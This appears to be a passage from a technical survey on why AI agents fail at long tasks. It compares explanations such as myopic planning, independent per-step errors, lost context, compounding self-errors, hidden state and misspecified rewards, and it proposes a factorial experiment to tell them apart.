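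METR runs models in ordinary agent software, such as ReAct and Claude Code, in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. It doesn't count work that splits into independent pieces as one long task, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The general claim that step-by-step agents can't handle long tasks is therefore false, but it may still be true that they fail where the best way to start looks worse than the alternatives.

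The measurements don't show how the agents succeed. A model might simulate consequences in its written reasoning, or it might have learned in training which actions tend to lead to success. Control theory allows for both, since an accurate end value can replace lookahead. The time a task takes a human is also a poor guide to how many difficult decisions it involves, because a week of careful but routine work may contain only a few.

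Doubling a task's length also doesn't always add the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks of 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

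The update also found weaknesses that task length doesn't explain. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Scoring an argument takes few steps, so a short planning horizon is an unlikely cause. The reward is a more likely one, because training is harder when success can't be checked automatically.

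### Independent errors

The simplest rival explanation needs no planning failure, only independent errors, such as the 1% chance of a fatal mistake per step that leaves about 37% of 100-step tasks successful. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give the number of steps at which success falls to a level s when each step succeeds with probability p:

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

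An agent that is 99% reliable per step has a 50% chance of completing a 69-step task. At 99.9% reliability, it has the same chance of completing a 693-step task. A small improvement in per-step reliability can therefore let an agent complete much longer tasks without any change in how it plans.

*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) applies this idea to METR's data, using a constant chance of failure for each minute the task would take a human. Under this model, an agent's 80% horizon is about a third of its 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon were 40 hours, the 80% horizon would be about 13 hours and the 99% horizon only 35 minutes.

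Ord later concluded that the chance of failure falls as a task goes on. Zhao (2026) shows in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that METR's curve can't establish this, because tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose half of all tasks have a 1% chance of error per step and the other half have 10%. The average chance starts at 5.5%. After 20 steps, most attempts at the hard tasks have already failed, so the average among surviving attempts is about 2.2%, even though the chance of error per step never changed within any task.

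METR reports that in repeated attempts at tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every attempt had a 50% chance of success, six attempts at a task would all have the same result only 3% of the time. Failures therefore depend heavily on the task, so a single error rate for all tasks is wrong. The pattern fits a myopic agent repeating bad choices, but it also fits an agent that lacks knowledge or a task that is harder for AI.

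Repeated attempts can also test whether the error rate is constant within each task. If it were, succeeding four times in a row would be as hard as succeeding once on a task four times as long, so the 50% horizon for four successes would be a quarter of the usual one. Zhao cites Merlet Echavarría's analysis of METR's data, in which the horizon for four successes was shorter by a factor of only about 2.3 to 2.4. In Zhao's model, that means the chance of error rises during a task. But this conclusion assumes that the start of a long task is as easy as a short task with the same steps.

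### Longer inputs and lost context

Zhao tested that assumption by giving Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model, chains of simple arithmetic in which each result feeds into the next. The model had full instructions, so it had nothing to plan. Each 24-step task was the first half of a 48-step task, and the model attempted 100 tasks of each length eight times. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 attempts when the task ended there, but in 573 of 800 when the task continued to step 48.

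The effect appeared again in three further sets of tasks, one of which used another model, gpt-oss-20b. In one set, Zhao separated the causes. The longer list of numbers in the prompt caused a drop of 11.5 percentage points, and the request for more results caused a drop of 1.3. A sentence added to some of the prompts offset 3.3 points, leaving a total drop of 9.5. The longer list added only 144 tokens, so the model was far from running out of space.

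Longer tasks usually come with longer inputs, and in Zhao's experiments longer inputs alone made the same early steps less reliable. So a drop in accuracy on longer tasks doesn't by itself show that agents choose short-sightedly.

Real agents also lose information, in several ways that Chen and colleagues describe. Models use material in the middle of a long input less reliably than material near the ends. Software that summarises old steps to save space can drop a constraint that the agent needs later. Memory systems do badly when earlier facts have changed, with an average accuracy of 27.9% across seven systems in one benchmark.

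Lost context doesn't account for every breakdown either. In Vending-Bench, agents run a simulated vending-machine business over more than 20 million tokens. The capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model had some runs in which it fell into a loop, and recovery was rare. These breakdowns had no clear connection to the context window filling up.

### Mistakes that lead to more mistakes

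Sinha and colleagues found that a model's own errors can make later ones more likely. They gave models a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At every turn, the models received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. As in Zhao's tasks, the models had the plan and all the knowledge they needed.

All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but by turn 15 even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its tasks. A constant error rate would have to be about 4.5% per turn to produce this result, which is hard to reconcile with a nearly perfect start.

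The researchers then rewrote the record of earlier turns and measured accuracy at turn 100. With an error-free record, the largest models were still nearly perfect. The more wrong answers they inserted, the less accurate the models became. A likely reason is that a language model learns to continue text in the style it has seen so far, so mistakes in the record lead to more mistakes.

Models trained to reason before answering did not show this effect, even when the entire record was wrong. Reasoning also let models do far more in a single turn. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, while Claude 4 Sonnet could add 432. If GPT-5's errors were independent, it would make about one error every 10,000 steps. The effect is therefore a weaker explanation for current reasoning models' failures on long tasks, though Sinha and colleagues also found it in agents on ALFWorld, GAIA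 and WebShop.

### Hidden state, wrong rewards and unstable training

Sometimes an agent doesn't yet have the information it needs to make a good choice. Chen and colleagues built PIVOT, a planning system, because plans made before any contact with the environment routinely violate constraints that appear only during execution. A longer plan doesn't help if the agent can't see the constraint. In the Diplomacy experiment, comparing more moves helped only when the simulator had the other players' orders.

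A badly specified reward also causes failures that more foresight won't fix. *ViStep-RL* (2026) trained agents that work from images and compared two ways to reward progress. At each step, one rewarded the change in progress and the other rewarded the current level of progress. An agent that stays halfway through a task for ten steps receives a total of 0.5 under the first rule and 5 under the second.

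On the main test set, the agent rewarded for changes in progress succeeded 25.8% of the time, the agent rewarded for its current level of progress 22.6%, and an agent with no progress reward 23.8%. Rewarding the current level was therefore no better than giving no progress reward, and possibly worse.

Training on long outputs can also fail when the reward is correct and covers the whole task. A training algorithm usually learns from attempts written by a slightly older version of the model. Cai, Wu and colleagues (2026) show in *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* how small differences between the versions build up. If the logarithm of the probability ratio for each token varies by 0.01, the variance of the exact correction for these differences is 0.01 after 100 tokens but 1.7 after 10,000. Standard methods leave out most of this correction, and in the paper's experiments training eventually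 collapsed as outputs grew. The paper's method corrects for part of the drift and improved average scores over GRPO by up to 48% in mathematics and 12% in competitive programming. The experiments didn't include agents that use tools. Zhang describes another training failure, in which agents with only a final reward settle into repeating a few safe actions.

### Predictions that separate the explanations

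Chen and colleagues find no general theory of failure on long tasks. They treat independent errors as a baseline, and real agents depart from it in several ways. But the explanations make different predictions, so experiments can distinguish between them.

| Explanation | Where failures begin | What should help |
|---|---|---|
| Myopia | at attractive wrong choices, often early | forcing the right choice, or a better end value |
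| Independent errors | equally likely at every step | fewer errors at every step |
| Own earlier mistakes | after a first mistake | deleting mistakes from the record |
| Lost context | when the agent needs old information | putting the information back |
| Hidden state | when something unseen matters | revealing it |
| Wrong reward | where reward and success conflict | changing the reward |

Independent errors and myopia differ most clearly in how much it helps to correct the agent's first choice. If an agent has an independent 1% chance of error at each of 100 steps, forcing the first step to be right raises its success rate from 36.6% to 37.0%. If a myopic agent makes a fatal first choice half the time, forcing the right one doubles its success rate.

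In short tasks, the contrast is weaker. With four steps that each succeed 80% of the time, forcing the first to be correct raises success from 41% to 51% even without myopia. Wang and colleagues' questions require only a few links, so a large gain from a correct first link wouldn't be enough by itself to show myopia. Their stronger evidence is that the correct first link erased the difference between the strategies.

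Any agent with a high error rate makes its first error early, so early errors show myopia only if the wrong choice also scores well and the agent prefers it again when it starts over.

Chen and colleagues describe TRAJEVAL, a diagnostic that follows a coding agent's progress through a repair, and report that capable models often reach the right code and then fail. This is evidence against early mistakes being the main cause, though an agent could still make a short-sighted choice once it starts editing.

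### A factorial experiment

Most studies change one part of an agent or several parts together. A factorial experiment would test every combination of the four quantities in the theory:

- planning horizon: 1, 3 or 10 steps;
- end value: none, a trained PRM or exact V\*;
- commitment length: one step or the whole plan;
- simulator: exact or learned.

With a one-step plan, the two commitment lengths are the same, which leaves 30 combinations. The environment must be resettable and small enough to compute V\*, and it must contain some attractive wrong choices that the agent can't undo. ALFWorld might work if the researchers added such choices.

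Task length should also vary, with the opening decisions kept the same, as in Zhao's experiments. Padding the shorter prompts would keep input length constant. Each combination should have the same token budget, since longer plans would otherwise get more computation.

Control theory predicts how the four factors interact. In a deterministic environment, the horizon and the commitment length should not matter if the simulator and V\* are exact. Without an end value, success should depend strongly on whether the plan reaches the reward. With a learned simulator, longer plans should help less, and replanning at every step should help more. If the agent mostly fails because it executes good plans badly, none of the factors should matter much.

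Detecting a difference between 50% and 60% success takes about 390 runs on each side. In this design, every run counts towards several comparisons, so about 33 runs of each combination would be enough to test the effect of commitment. Detecting an interaction of the same size takes about four times as many runs, or roughly 3,900 in total, which is feasible in a text simulator.

Several studies cover parts of this design. In ALFWorld, Wang and colleagues compared carrying out whole plans with replanning at every step, but only for tree search and with one way of scoring plans. The truck study tested five horizons, each with and without an end value, but replanned at every step and used a single traffic model. Chen and Chen varied prediction accuracy but looked only one step ahead.

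Chen and colleagues describe another study, which varied how often an agent plans. On tool-calling tasks with data, an agent that made a complete plan and revised it only when necessary was as accurate as one that reasoned before every action, and it used a third to a half as many tokens. Frequent replanning should matter little in such a predictable environment. According to the survey, no one has yet tested whether it matters more in an unpredictable one.
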